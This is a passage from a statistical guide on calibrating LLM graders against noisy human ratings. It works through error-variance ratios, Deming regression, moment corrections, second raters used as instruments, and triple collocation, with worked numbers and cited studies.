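
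| Human design | Human error variance | Model error variance used | λ | Deming slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different people | 2.0 | 1.6 (all of it) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Same person twice | 0.5 | 1.6 (all of it) | 3.20 | 0.60 |
| Different people | 2.0 | 0.4 (repeats only) | 0.20 | 1.11 |
| Same person twice | 0.5 | 0.4 (repeats only) | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row gives the right slope only because I chose numbers in which three-quarters of each error variance is persistent. The comparison looks fair because the person and the grader both repeat the task, but there is no reason to expect real raters and graders to have the same persistent share.

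There is little evidence on how much human rating error comes from people being inconsistent with themselves and how much from differences between people. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language processing, reported having the same people rate items again. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared repeat ratings by the same person as well as ratings by different people. Participants rated the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, with the order reversed, their new rating was never more than one point from the old one, so the variance of the error within a person's ratings was at most 0.5. Different people agreed much less. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement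 and about 0 for chance, was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning.

*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) tested whether people depart from the consensus in stable ways. Participants rated scenarios on 17 questions about emotion. Each participant's typical pattern of departures across the questions was compared between two halves of the scenarios, and the correlation was 0.66. Subtracting each participant's average score made no difference, so the pattern reflected more than general strictness. However, the result is about patterns across 17 questions, so it doesn't show how large q would be for a single harm rating.

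### Separating strictness from disagreement

Suppose two people rate the same four responses. Person A gives 5, 3, 8 and 6, and person B gives 3, 2, 7 and 2. The differences are 2, 1, 1 and 4, with a mean of 2, so A scores two points higher on average. The variance of the differences around that mean is (0 + 1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. Half of it, 1, estimates the response-specific error variance of one person. The formula for repeated grades, Σd²/(2n), would give 22/8 = 2.75 because it includes the gap in strictness in the error.

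With k people who all rate the same n responses, the estimate is

response-specific variance = Σ_i Σ_j (h_ij − h̄_i − h̄_j + h̄)² / [(n − 1)(k − 1)]

where h̄_i is the average score of response i, h̄_j is the average score that person j gives, and h̄ is the overall average. What remains after subtracting the two averages contains q and r, plus any difference in how far people stretch the scale.

If one person or one fixed panel rates every response, strictness shifts all the human scores by the same amount. This changes the intercept but not the slope, so strictness doesn't belong in σ_h². If different people rate different responses, some responses get a stricter rater than others, and the variance of c adds to σ_h².

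Three human raters also scored Kishore's simulated emails by English learners. The variance was 0.871 between emails, 0.145 from differences in rater strictness and 0.391 from response-specific error. If a single rater scored every email, the reliability would be 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391) = 0.69. If a different rater scored each email, strictness would add to the error variance, raising it to 0.536 and lowering the reliability to 0.62.

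Differences in strictness can be much larger than that. Four raters in *Too Late to Prune* (2026) scored 148 submissions from a study of creative teamwork, and their estimated strictness ranged from −1.37 to +0.94 points. Krippendorff's alpha was close to zero because it counts such gaps as disagreement, yet the raters' scores for the teams had correlations between 0.35 and 0.55. All four scored every submission, so the gaps cancelled when the study compared teams. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) also found that ignoring strictness made ratings of chatbot dialogues look less reliable than they were. An evaluator who takes σ_h² from a published agreement statistic needs to know whether that statistic counts differences in strictness as disagreement.

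### Averaging several people's scores

If k people rate each response and the evaluator averages their scores, the error variance falls to σ_h²/k, because both slips and settled disagreements tend to cancel. If one person rates each response k times, averaging reduces only the error from slips. In the worked example, averaging ratings from four people gives an error variance of 0.5, while averaging four ratings from one person gives 1.5 + 0.5/4 = 1.63.

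The evaluator has to recompute λ whenever the number of people changes:

| People per response | Human error variance | Correct λ | Deming slope if λ stays at 0.8 | Ordinary slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.6 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 1.03 | 0.76 |

With the correct λ, the Deming slope is 0.80 in every row. With five people and the old λ, the evaluator would conclude that the grader doesn't compress the scale at all, and ordinary regression would come closer to the true slope.

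Reliability also rises with averaging. If one person's ratings have reliability ρ, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k people's ratings as kρ/[1 + (k − 1)ρ]. Papers may report reliability for one rater or for the average. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) reports both how well a typical rater agrees with the rest of the group and how reliable the group's average is, for a dataset with about 17 ratings per item. With the variances in the worked example, reliability would be 0.67 for one person and 0.97 for the average of 17 people.

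The error variance of the human scores equals their variance times one minus their reliability. In the worked example, that is 6 × (1 − 0.67), or about 2. The variance and the reliability must describe the same kind of score. Combining the variance of single ratings, 6, with the reliability of an average, 0.97, would give an error variance of only about 0.17.

### How reliable human ratings are

Some recent safety studies report enough to estimate σ_h² roughly. In *FIGS* (2026), trained raters scored the severity of sycophancy in conversations on a four-point scale. Two raters gave the same score a little over half the time and were within one point 91.9% of the time, so about 38% of pairs differed by one point and 8% by two or three. Half the average squared difference, which estimates σ_h², is between 0.35 and 0.56, depending on how many of that 8% were three points apart. This estimate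 includes differences in strictness between raters.

Agreement was much worse in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), where three certified psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate 360 chatbot responses giving mental-health advice on eight factors. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. If we take those figures as the reliability of one psychiatrist's scores, an ordinary regression on those scores would shrink the slope by 70% to 91%. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' scores would have a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56 by the Spearman–Brown formula. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm, so a σ_h² estimated on milder topics would be too small for these.

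A dataset with many raters per item allows a more detailed analysis. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part of the collection, 123 people in the US each judged all 350 conversations, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. Because everyone judged every conversation, an evaluator can separate strictness from response-specific disagreement. The average of so many people's ratings is also close to T, so the evaluator can repeatedly draw three raters at random and see how far their average typically falls from it. The evaluator can't separate settled disagreement from slips unless people also judged some conversations twice.

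Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. This filtering can change σ_h², so the raters used to estimate it should be screened with the same checks as the raters used for calibration.

Some very low reliability figures describe average scores rather than a rating of one response. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 LLM grader configurations with workers' ratings of whether AI-written work would be acceptable in their own occupation. They randomly split each occupation's raters in half and correlated the two halves' average scores across 237 occupations. The median correlation over 200 splits was 0.049, which gives a reliability of 0.093 for the full averages under the Spearman–Brown formula. The same method gave 0.065 for individual tasks and 0.731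 for job families, which pool far more ratings.

A reliability of 0.093 does not mean that 91% of the variance in a worker's rating is error, because the two halves rated different responses to different tasks and could differ even if every worker were perfectly accurate. The occupations may also have similar true averages, which would lower the reliability. Each response had only one rating, and Lyu and Thompson say that their calculation can't replace repeated ratings of the same response.

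This gap matters for interpreting their main calibration result, that the graders' calibrated scores explained at most 8.5% of the variance in individual workers' ratings. With independent errors and a straight-line relationship, the share explained is the product of the two reliabilities. A grader reliability of 0.85 and a worker reliability of 0.10 would produce 8.5%, and so would the same two values swapped.

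*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) shows again that measured reliability depends on what is being measured. The 63 raters of maths lessons had passed a certification exam and attended calibration meetings every two weeks, but the reliability of their ratings was only 0.09 to 0.15 on the four rubric items the study focused on. Hardy was measuring the teacher's skill, so a real difference between two lessons by the same teacher counted as error. When two of the raters scored the same lesson, their scores on those items correlated at 0.27 to 0.32.

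Direct comparisons of human and model error are rarer still. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), scores averaged over two raters and two writing tasks had a reliability of 0.81 for people and 0.71 for AI raters. The variance from disagreements about particular writers and tasks was also larger for the AI raters. These results suggest that the AI raters were noisier, but the reliability coefficients include variation between tasks and don't capture any error that the AI raters share.

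Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, compared the sources of variation in expert and LLM errors when rating maths lessons. They defined error as the squared gap between a lesson's rating and the teacher's estimated effect on students' learning. For expert raters, none of the variation in this error came from differences in overall strictness, and 59% came from the rubric item and its combination with the lesson. For 16 LLMs, these accounted for only 15%, and much of the rest depended on combinations of model, prompt, item and lesson.

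λ can't be calculated from these percentages, because each is a share of a different total. Experts could also rate a lesson perfectly and still be far from the learning measure, if good teaching as the rubric defines it doesn't always raise test scores. The comparison does suggest that a human error structure is a poor guide to a model's, and that the evaluator should measure both.

### Is disagreement an error?

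Jafari and colleagues object to treating their psychiatrists' disagreement as measurement error. In interviews, one psychiatrist put safety first, another put keeping the patient engaged first, and the third emphasised culture. Each approach was coherent, but the same response earned different scores under each. Aroyo and colleagues describe differences between raters as diversity, to avoid assuming that the differences should be removed. Some of the safety benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) saw low agreement as an obstacle to a useful benchmark, while others saw it as a natural feature of a contested subject.

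Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, turn the objection into a model. They argue that some items have several correct ratings, because the item or the rubric is ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. In their model, a rating arises in three steps:

1. Each rater has a stable response set, which contains every option that the rater would consistently endorse as reasonable after careful thought.
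2. The rater may make a mistake, such as overlooking a reasonable option.
3. If the form allows only one answer, a rater with several options in mind has to choose between them.

For each item, the observed ratings are O = F(Eθ), where θ is the share of raters with each stable response set, E contains the probabilities of mistakes, and F contains the probabilities of choosing each option from a set.

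Suppose 40% of people think only "toxic" is a reasonable label for a comment, 20% think only "not toxic" is, and 40% think both are. If people in the last group choose "toxic" a quarter of the time, 50% of all ratings will be "toxic". If a grader's interpretations matched the population's exactly but it chose "toxic" in three-quarters of the ambiguous cases, 70% of its ratings would be "toxic". The 20-point gap comes entirely from the requirement to choose one label.

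Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial LLMs as graders of toxicity. The grader selected using the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected using their own approach. This is good evidence that forcing raters to give a single answer can mislead an evaluator who is choosing between graders. Correcting for this requires more than ordinary ratings, because the same 50% could come from a population in which nobody is in doubt and half say "toxic". To tell the two cases apart, the evaluator could ask raters to mark every option they consider reasonable. The model also assumes that all raters with the same response set are equally likely to make mistakes.

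A calibration needs a target even when several ratings are defensible. Lyu and Thompson say they measure agreement with workers who have experience in the occupation, and they make no claim about an objective truth. If T is the population's average rating, then a person's distance from T is an error in estimating that average, whether or not the person is mistaken about anything. The evaluator can therefore agree with Jafari and colleagues about what disagreement means and still include that disagreement in σ_h².

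The choice of target changes the line as well as λ. Suppose the company wants its grader to match one senior reviewer, whose scores have the worked example's variances. The reviewer's settled opinions are now part of T, and only the slips are error. The variance of T rises from 4 to 5.5, and σ_h² falls from 2 to 0.5. The covariance with the model scores is still 3.2, so the slope is 3.2/5.5 = 0.58 instead of 0.80. The model's error variance rises to 4.16 − 3.2²/5.5 = 2.30 because the grader's scores don't track the reviewer's personal views, and λ becomes 4.6. The grader compresses the scale by a fifth relative to the population and by about two-fifths relative to the reviewer. Having the reviewer rate the same responses twice is the right way to measure human error for this target.

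An average can also be a poor target. If half the population would rate a response 2 and the other half 8, T is 5, a score that nobody would give. If the evaluator can identify the groups, calibrating the grader to each group separately preserves the disagreement.

### Calculating the ratio

Once the evaluator has chosen a target, the calculation has six steps:

1. **Choose the responses.** Draw them from the calibration set and use the same ones for both error variances, since some responses are harder to rate than others.
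2. **Collect the ratings.** Have at least two people from the target population rate each response independently, and have the LLM grader score it at least twice with the prompt and settings used in the calibration.
3. **Calculate the error variance of one person.** Use the response-specific variance, and add the variance of strictness if different people rate different responses in the calibration.
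4. **Divide by the number of people** whose scores are averaged to produce h.
5. **Calculate the model's error variance.** Divide the repeat variance by the number of gradings averaged to produce m, then add the best available estimate of persistent error, undivided.
6. **Divide the model's error variance by the human one.**

In the worked example, suppose h is the average of three people and m is a single grading. The human error variance is 2/3 = 0.67, the model's is 0.4 + 1.2 = 1.6, and λ is 2.4. Averaging five gradings for m would reduce the model's error variance to 0.4/5 + 1.2 = 1.28 and λ to 1.92.

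Kishore's simulation has error variances for both the human raters and the LLM grader on the same emails, so we can calculate λ for different amounts of averaging. The panel in this table uses each combination of three models and four prompt wordings once.

| Model score | Human score | Model error variance | Human error variance | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grading | One person | 0.386 | 0.391 | 0.99 |
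| One grading | Average of three | 0.386 | 0.130 | 2.96 |
| Panel average | One person | 0.079 | 0.391 | 0.20 |
| Panel average | Average of three | 0.079 | 0.130 | 0.61 |

λ varies by a factor of about 15, even though the raters, models and emails are the same throughout. In the top row, using only the repeat noise of 0.108 would give a λ of 0.28 instead of 0.99.

Persistent model error is the hardest part to estimate, and repeated ratings from both the human and the LLM aren't enough to isolate it. *Statistical Models for Assessing Agreement in Method Comparison Studies with Replicate Measurements* (Carstensen, Simpson and Gurrin, 2008) models two medical instruments that each measure every patient several times. Its model estimates each instrument's repeat variance and how much the instruments persistently disagree about particular patients. But with only two instruments, it can't determine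 how much of the persistent disagreement comes from each. The same is true of one human rater and one LLM grader who both score everything twice. Adding more human raters makes it possible to estimate the human share. The statistical model also assumes that both instruments use the same units, so it would count a compressed scale as persistent disagreement.

Extra human raters also reduce the effect of a mistake in estimating the model's error variance. If the evaluator in the worked example counts only repeat noise as the model's error, the Deming slope is 1.11 with one person per response, 1.02 with three and 0.90 with ten. An evaluator who trusts the estimate of the human error variance but not the model's can leave out λ and subtract σ_h² from the variance of h, as in the earlier derivation.

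The repeat measurements must also be of the same thing. Carstensen and colleagues describe 61 babies whose blood oxygen was measured by two methods on up to three occasions. The babies' real oxygen levels changed between occasions, which affected both methods. When the analysis adjusted for this, one method's repeat variance was 3.2 times the other's. Without the adjustment, the ratio was only 1.7, because the real changes inflated both variances. Scoring a new chatbot response at each repeat would also inflate both variances and pull the ratio towards 1.

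### How precisely duplicates determine the ratio

Suppose two people rate each of n responses and the grader scores each one twice. If the errors are normal and their variance is the same across responses, the estimated ratio divided by the true ratio follows an F distribution. An approximate 95% interval for the true ratio then runs from the estimate divided by e^(3.92/√n) to the estimate multiplied by e^(3.92/√n).

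| Responses with duplicates | Factor either way | Interval if λ is estimated at 0.8 | Deming slopes over that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.1 | 0.38 to 1.68 | 0.98 to 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.53 to 1.20 | 0.90 to 0.72 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 0.67 to 0.96 | 0.84 to 0.76 |

The slopes in the last column assume that the variances and covariance of the scores are known exactly. With 100 duplicated responses, uncertainty about λ is somewhat smaller than the sampling uncertainty from a calibration set of 200, which gave an interval of 0.67 to 0.93.

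Having the model grade each response five times instead of twice reduces the factor for 100 responses from 1.5 to 1.4. Even unlimited gradings would reduce it only to 1.3, because the human variance would still be estimated from only 100 pairs. If some responses produce much larger errors than others, the true intervals are wider than these.

The intervals account only for the errors that the duplicates measure. In the worked example, repeated gradings miss the persistent error and give a ratio of about 0.2. With 100 responses, the interval would be roughly 0.13 to 0.30, with slopes from 1.16 to 1.03. More responses would narrow the interval around 0.2 without correcting for the missed error.

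The variance in strictness is hard to estimate for a different reason, because the estimate's precision depends on the number of raters, however many responses they rate. In Kishore's simulation, the variance in strictness among three LLMs was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.020 to 4.136. An evaluator with three human raters would face similar uncertainty. The simplest solution is to have the same people rate the whole calibration set, so that their strictness doesn't enter σ_h².

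### Carrying the uncertainty into the slope

The bootstrap described earlier can also include uncertainty about λ in the slope's uncertainty. Each draw has to keep all the human and model scores for a response together. The evaluator then recalculates both error variances and λ from the drawn responses and refits the Deming line with the new λ.

If the same response appears twice in a draw, the evaluator should label the copies as different responses. Otherwise the software will treat the copied scores as extra ratings that agree perfectly, and both error variances will be too small. If only some responses have duplicate ratings, the evaluator should draw from those and from the rest separately, so that every draw contains enough responses with duplicate ratings to estimate λ.

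Lyu and Thompson's dataset has about five AI responses to each version of a task, so they draw whole tasks to keep related responses together.

Drawing responses at random doesn't show how the result would change with different raters, or how uncertain it is when the estimate of persistent error comes from another study and stays the same in every draw. The evaluator can account for the uncertainty in that estimate by drawing a new value from a plausible range each time. In the worked example, a range from 0.8 to 1.6 for the persistent error would put λ between 0.6 and 1.0, and the slope between 0.87 and 0.75, before any sampling error.

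## Designs that recover the line without a variance ratio

In 1996 the statisticians Raymond Carroll and David Ruppert objected that Deming regression often makes the slope too steep. Analysts tend to estimate the variance ratio from how much repeated measurements vary, which is correct only if the true values of the two quantities lie exactly on a line. Otherwise there is more scatter, called equation error, that doesn't show up in repeated measurements. An evaluator can avoid this problem by correcting for the human error alone, which requires a second person's rating of at least some responses but no estimate of the model's error.

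### Equation error

Equation error is the scatter around the line m = α + βT that would remain even if an evaluator knew every response's true score and averaged away all of the grader's repeat noise. For an LLM grader, it is the persistent error described earlier, which makes the grader overrate some responses and underrate others every time. The equivalent for a laboratory instrument is a matrix effect, caused by other substances in the sample.

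More ratings don't solve the problem. In the worked example, counting only the grader's repeat noise gave a ratio of 0.2 and a Deming slope of 1.11. Now let the evaluator average k people's scores and k gradings for each response. Both measured error variances fall by the same factor, so the ratio stays at 0.2. The key quantity in the slope formula is then

s_mm − λs_hh = (3.76 + 0.4/k) − 0.2(4 + 2/k) = 2.96

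for every k, so the slope is 1.11 however many ratings the evaluator collects.

In *Statistical methods for comparison of two inaccurate measurement procedures*, Manuilova (2013) simulated the laboratory version. Each data set had 100 samples and a true slope of 1. The two instruments had equal repeat errors, with a standard deviation one tenth that of the true values. The new instrument also had a matrix effect, with a standard deviation between 0.5 and 10 times that of its repeat error. Over 2,000 data sets per setting, Deming regression estimated the slope well when the matrix effect was no larger than the repeat error, and overestimated it when the matrix effect was much larger. The slope formula gives large-sample estimates of 1.02 when the matrix effect is twice the repeat error, 1.13 at five times and 1.62 at ten times. Increasing the repeats from 2 to 10 did not reduce the bias.

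The bias at the lower settings is small because Manuilova's true values varied widely relative to the errors. In the worked example, the true scores vary much less relative to the errors, so the slope is 38% too steep even though the standard deviation of the persistent error is only 1.7 times that of the repeat noise.

### Subtracting the human error

As noted before the derivation of the Deming slope, an evaluator who knows the human error variance can subtract it and leave the model's error alone:

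β = Cov(h, m) / [Var(h) − σ_h²] = 3.2/(6 − 2) = 0.80

Statisticians call this a moment correction because it uses moments of the data, namely variances and covariances. Both kinds of model error drop out of the covariance if they are unrelated to the true scores and to the human errors. In Manuilova's simulations, this was the only method that gave an unbiased slope when the new instrument had a strong matrix effect. Without a matrix effect, its estimates varied only slightly more than those of Deming regression.

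With the slope in hand, the evaluator can also work out the persistent error, which repeated grading could not reveal:

1. The variance of the true scores is 6 − 2 = 4.
2. The part of the model's variance that the true scores explain is 0.8² × 4 = 2.56.
3. The model's error variance is 4.16 − 2.56 = 1.6.
4. Subtracting the repeat variance of 0.4 leaves 1.2 of persistent error.

When Manuilova simulated data with no matrix effect, the equivalent estimate was negative about half the time. A small positive value is therefore weak evidence of persistent error, and the evaluator should bootstrap it before relying on it.

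The moment correction needs the whole human error variance. Manuilova also simulated equal matrix effects in both instruments, and the results reversed. Deming regression was unbiased because the two instruments had equal total error variances and equal repeat variances. The moment correction gave too shallow a slope because the repeat variance on the reference instrument didn't include its matrix effect. At the strongest setting, the correction's large-sample slope is 0.5 instead of 1.

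An evaluator would make the same mistake by having one person rate everything twice, which captures only the slips and gives a slope of 0.58. Evaluators can instead ask a second person, whose settled disagreements are different, while a laboratory may have no second reference instrument with different matrix effects.

Neither approach makes individual scores more accurate. If the persistent error varies with features the evaluator can observe, such as length, modelling those features can reduce it. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) models an LLM grader's deviations from an underlying human score as a linear function of such features. On two benchmarks with six graders, the adjusted scores agreed better with human ratings.

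### A second person's rating as an instrument

Suppose two people, chosen independently, rate each response and give h₁ and h₂. The slope is then

β = Cov(m, h₂) / Cov(h₁, h₂) = 3.2/4 = 0.80

h₂ is an instrumental variable, a measurement used only to remove the effect of error in another measurement. The second person's errors are unrelated to the first person's and the grader's, so h₂ covaries with their scores only through T. The numerator is therefore βσ_T² and the denominator is σ_T², so the unknown variance of the true scores cancels, leaving β.

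Carroll and Ruppert (2002) present the same calculation as two regressions:

1. Regress h₁ on h₂. In the example, the slope is 4/6 = 0.67.
2. Use that line to predict h₁ for each response.
3. Regress m on the predictions. The slope of m on h₂ is 3.2/6 = 0.53, and dividing it by 0.67 gives 0.80.

The predictions are free of the first person's errors, and the first regression has already shrunk them to allow for the second person's.

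If the two raters are interchangeable, the evaluator can swap their roles and average the two covariances with m. This gives exactly the same answer as applying the moment correction to the average of the two scores, with the error variance estimated from the differences between them. The instrumental version is more flexible because the second rating doesn't have to be on the same scale as the first. If the second rater used only half the range, that rater's covariances with m and with the first rater would both halve, and the slope would still be 0.80.

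Carroll and Ruppert list three conditions for an instrument: it must be related to the true value, unrelated to the error in the measurement it corrects, and unrelated to the error in the outcome. They say that deciding whether a variable qualifies is difficult and subtle, since nobody observes the errors. Two raters who discuss their scores would violate the second condition. If their errors had a covariance of 0.5, the denominator would be 4.5 and the slope 0.71. An error that the raters share with the grader would violate the third condition and inflate the numerator.

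Their main example comes from a study of women's diets that measured each woman's intake with a questionnaire, six telephone interviews about the previous day's food, and diaries. The questionnaire corresponds to the model score and the interviews to the human score.

| Method | Slope | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Interviews treated as independent repeats | 0.77 | 0.16 |
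| Diaries as the instrument | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Some researchers worried that the interviews were not independent because they were held fairly close together. Correlated errors would make the interviews look more precise than they were and the correction too small, which is consistent with the gap between the last two rows. But that gap is well within the standard errors, so these data can't show whether the errors were correlated.

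### Why unreliable raters make the slope unstable

The instrumental slope divides by the covariance between two raters' scores. If the raters barely agree, this covariance is close to zero, and a small sampling error in it can change the slope a lot. The table below assumes 200 responses with two ratings each, normally distributed scores, and the example's slope and model error. The variance of a single rater's scores stays at 6. The intervals use each rater as an instrument for the other.

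| Reliability of one person | Covariance between raters | Approximate 95% interval for the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 4.0 | 0.67 to 0.93 |
| 0.50 | 3.0 | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 1.8 | 0.46 to 1.14 |
| 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.25 to 1.35 |

The first interval is as narrow as the one for Deming regression on 200 single ratings with λ known exactly. At a reliability of 0.20, the evaluator can't tell whether the grader compresses the scale or stretches it. At 0.10, the sample covariance would be negative about 8% of the time, and the slope would have the wrong sign or be far too large. The three psychiatrists who rated mental-health advice had reliabilities between 0.09 and 0.30, so two of them per response would be too few for a calibration set of this size.

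The moment correction has the same weakness. If the evaluator overestimates σ_h² as 2.5 in the worked example, the slope is 0.91. With a narrower set of responses, whose true scores have a variance of 1, the same mistake gives a slope of 0.8/(3 − 2.5) = 1.6, twice the correct value.

### The television-advertisement study

Marketing researchers have applied this approach to LLM labels. Overgoor, Knight and Bart (2025), in *(Mis)Measuring the Drivers of Ad Performance*, had people label the content of more than 10,000 video advertisements. They used these human labels as the benchmark and found that off-the-shelf models labelled some features badly enough to reverse their apparent effect on viewers' ratings of the advertisements.

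*Correcting Toward the Wrong Target*, a revised version of the paper, treats human and LLM labels as two noisy measurements. Its corpus has 10,489 nationally broadcast advertisements and 14,164 human annotations. Human labels are noisy partly because two people often disagree about whether an advertisement tells a story. Suppose storytelling raises an advertisement's rating by 1 point and the human labels have a reliability of 0.6. A regression on human labels would then find an effect of about 0.6. Correcting the LLM labels to match the human ones would also move the estimate toward 0.6, and adding more human-labelled advertisements would bring it closer to 0.6 instead of the true effect of 1 point.

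On some features, mostly those where people disagreed most, the uncorrected LLM labels gave effects closer to a reliability-adjusted estimate than the human labels did. Standard validation measures don't easily identify these features, so this result doesn't justify skipping the correction.

The paper's remedy is to use a second, independent rater as an instrument. It also warns that low rater reliability makes the correction both necessary and difficult, so the number of ratings needed depends on how reliable the raters are. The corpus averages 1.35 annotations per advertisement, so most advertisements must have had only one rater. With a similar mix of singly and doubly rated responses, an evaluator can estimate σ_h² from the responses that two people rated and apply the moment correction to the whole calibration set.

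### Three instruments

Two people and one grader are three measuring instruments, and three instruments are enough to estimate every error variance. Write γ for the slope of the second person's scores on T, in case that person uses a different scale. If all the errors are independent, the three covariances are

Cov(m, h₁) = βσ_T²

Cov(m, h₂) = βγσ_T²

Cov(h₁, h₂) = γσ_T²

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives β²σ_T², the part of the model's variance that comes from T. The rest is error:

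σ_m² = Var(m) − Cov(m, h₁)Cov(m, h₂)/Cov(h₁, h₂) = 4.16 − 3.2 × 3.2/4 = 1.6

The same calculation for the first person gives 6 − 4 × 3.2/3.2 = 2. The error-variance ratio λ is then 0.8, and entering it into the Deming formula gives the same slope of 0.80. The evaluator no longer needs λ to fit the line, but can use it to judge whether the grader or the human raters need more work.

An earlier form of this method comes from weapons testing, where a shell explodes once and nobody can measure the same explosion again. O'Bryon (1977), in *Estimation of Precision of Measurement and Product Variability*, restates the formulas that F. E. Grubbs published in 1948. With three instruments, the error variance of the first is

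σ₁² = S₁₁ + S₂₃ − S₁₂ − S₁₃

where S₁₁ is its variance and the other terms are covariances between pairs. Grubbs's formula assumes that all the instruments use the same scale. Applied to the worked example, it gives the grader an error variance of 4.16 + 4 − 3.2 − 3.2 = 1.76, because it counts the compression of the scale as error.

Grubbs also had a two-instrument version, which estimates each instrument's error variance by subtracting their covariance from its variance. In the example, that gives 6 − 3.2 = 2.8 for one person and 4.16 − 3.2 = 0.96 for the grader. The method assumes that β is 1, so an evaluator can't use these estimates to test whether it is. Lombard and Potgieter (2012) warn in *Another look at the Grubbs estimators* that even when the scales match, the two-instrument version often needs very large samples to give usable estimates and avoid negative variances.

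Earth scientists call their version triple collocation and usually trace it to a 1998 paper by Ad Stoffelen. They compare three sources for the same place and time, such as two satellite products and a weather balloon. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) uses a version from McColl and colleagues that treats one source as the reference and estimates the offset and scale of the other two, much as an evaluator treats one person's scale as the reference.

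Their practice offers some useful precautions:

- **Check all three pairs.** *Assimilation of the SCATSAR-SWI with SURFEX* (2020), a study of soil moisture in Austria, discarded locations where any pair of sources lacked a significant positive correlation. Dividing by a covariance near zero would have made the estimates meaningless.
- **Look into negative variances.** *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) attributes them to small samples and sets them to zero. They can also mean that the errors are correlated, so an evaluator should investigate before replacing them.
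- **Leave out sources that depend on the others.** The wind study excluded a well-known weather reconstruction, ERA5, because ERA5 incorporates both the satellite winds and the balloon readings. Its apparent error would have shrunk towards zero.

Related methods exist for categorical labels. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses three or more imperfect labels per item, from people or models, when no correct labels are available.

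### Why a second LLM is a poor third instrument

The formulas require independent errors, but LLM graders tend to make some of the same mistakes. An evaluator who used one person and two LLM graders to save money would probably violate this requirement, although the formulas would still give an answer.

Suppose a second LLM has the same slope and error variance as the first. In the worked example, 0.4 of the model's persistent error variance was common to all available graders, so the covariance between the two LLMs is 0.8² × 4 + 0.4 = 2.96. Using the second LLM as the instrument gives a slope of 2.96/3.2 = 0.93 instead of 0.8, so most of the compression seems to disappear. If the two models came from the same family and also shared the 0.5 of error variance that depends on the choice of model, the slope would be 1.08.

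*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (Espinal Maya, 2026) recommends this kind of instrument and prefers two models from the same family. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 18,796 work tasks for how much AI could help with them, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored a sample of the same tasks. With Sonnet's scores as the instrument for Haiku's, the estimated relationship between Haiku's scores and wages rose from 0.080 to 0.100. Espinal Maya takes the increase as direct evidence of ordinary measurement error that the method corrects. But an instrument can raise the estimate even if the two models share many errors, and the correction would then be too small.

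The study's correlations give reason to doubt that the models' errors are independent. On 114 tasks that three models scored, Haiku and Sonnet correlated at 0.77, Haiku and GPT-4o-mini at 0.41, and Sonnet and GPT-4o-mini at 0.31. Espinal Maya prefers Claude models as instruments for each other because they agree more, but shared errors would also make them agree more. Applying the three-instrument formula to these correlations gives Haiku a reliability of 0.77 × 0.41/0.31 = 1.02, which is impossible because it implies a negative error variance. GPT-4o-mini's reliability is only 0.17. With 114 tasks, sampling error could explain the impossible value, but so could errors that the two Claude models share.

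A second LLM is more useful when there are two human raters, because the evaluator can then compare the covariance between the LLMs with the value predicted from the human ratings, 3.2 × 3.2/4 = 2.56. In the example, the covariance exceeds this value by 0.4, which is the error the two LLMs share, as long as neither shares errors with the human raters.

### What to buy with a fixed budget

*The Hidden Ops Org Behind Your Evals* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co, roughly estimates that an LLM rating costs under a third of a cent, about a twentieth of the price of a crowd worker's rating. At that ratio, ten more LLM ratings cost about half as much as one more crowd worker's rating. The difference would be much greater for expert raters.

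Suppose the evaluator has one human rating and one model score for each of 200 responses, and can afford one of these additions:

| Addition | Relative cost | What the evaluator can conclude about the slope |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more model calls per response | 100 | Between 0.53 and 1.18 |
| One human rating for each of 200 new responses | 200 | Between 0.53 and 1.30 |
| A second person's rating of each response | 200 | About 0.80, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.93 |

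The cost column counts one human rating as 1. The first two ranges ignore sampling error. Ten more model calls measure the repeat noise very precisely, but even a thousand would leave the upper limit at 1.18, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the grader's persistent error and human error. New responses with single ratings make both limits more precise without bringing them closer together. Only the second rating separates human error from real differences between responses.

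Once every response has two human ratings, ten extra model calls per response narrow the interval by about 7%. This small gain may be worthwhile if calls are cheap.

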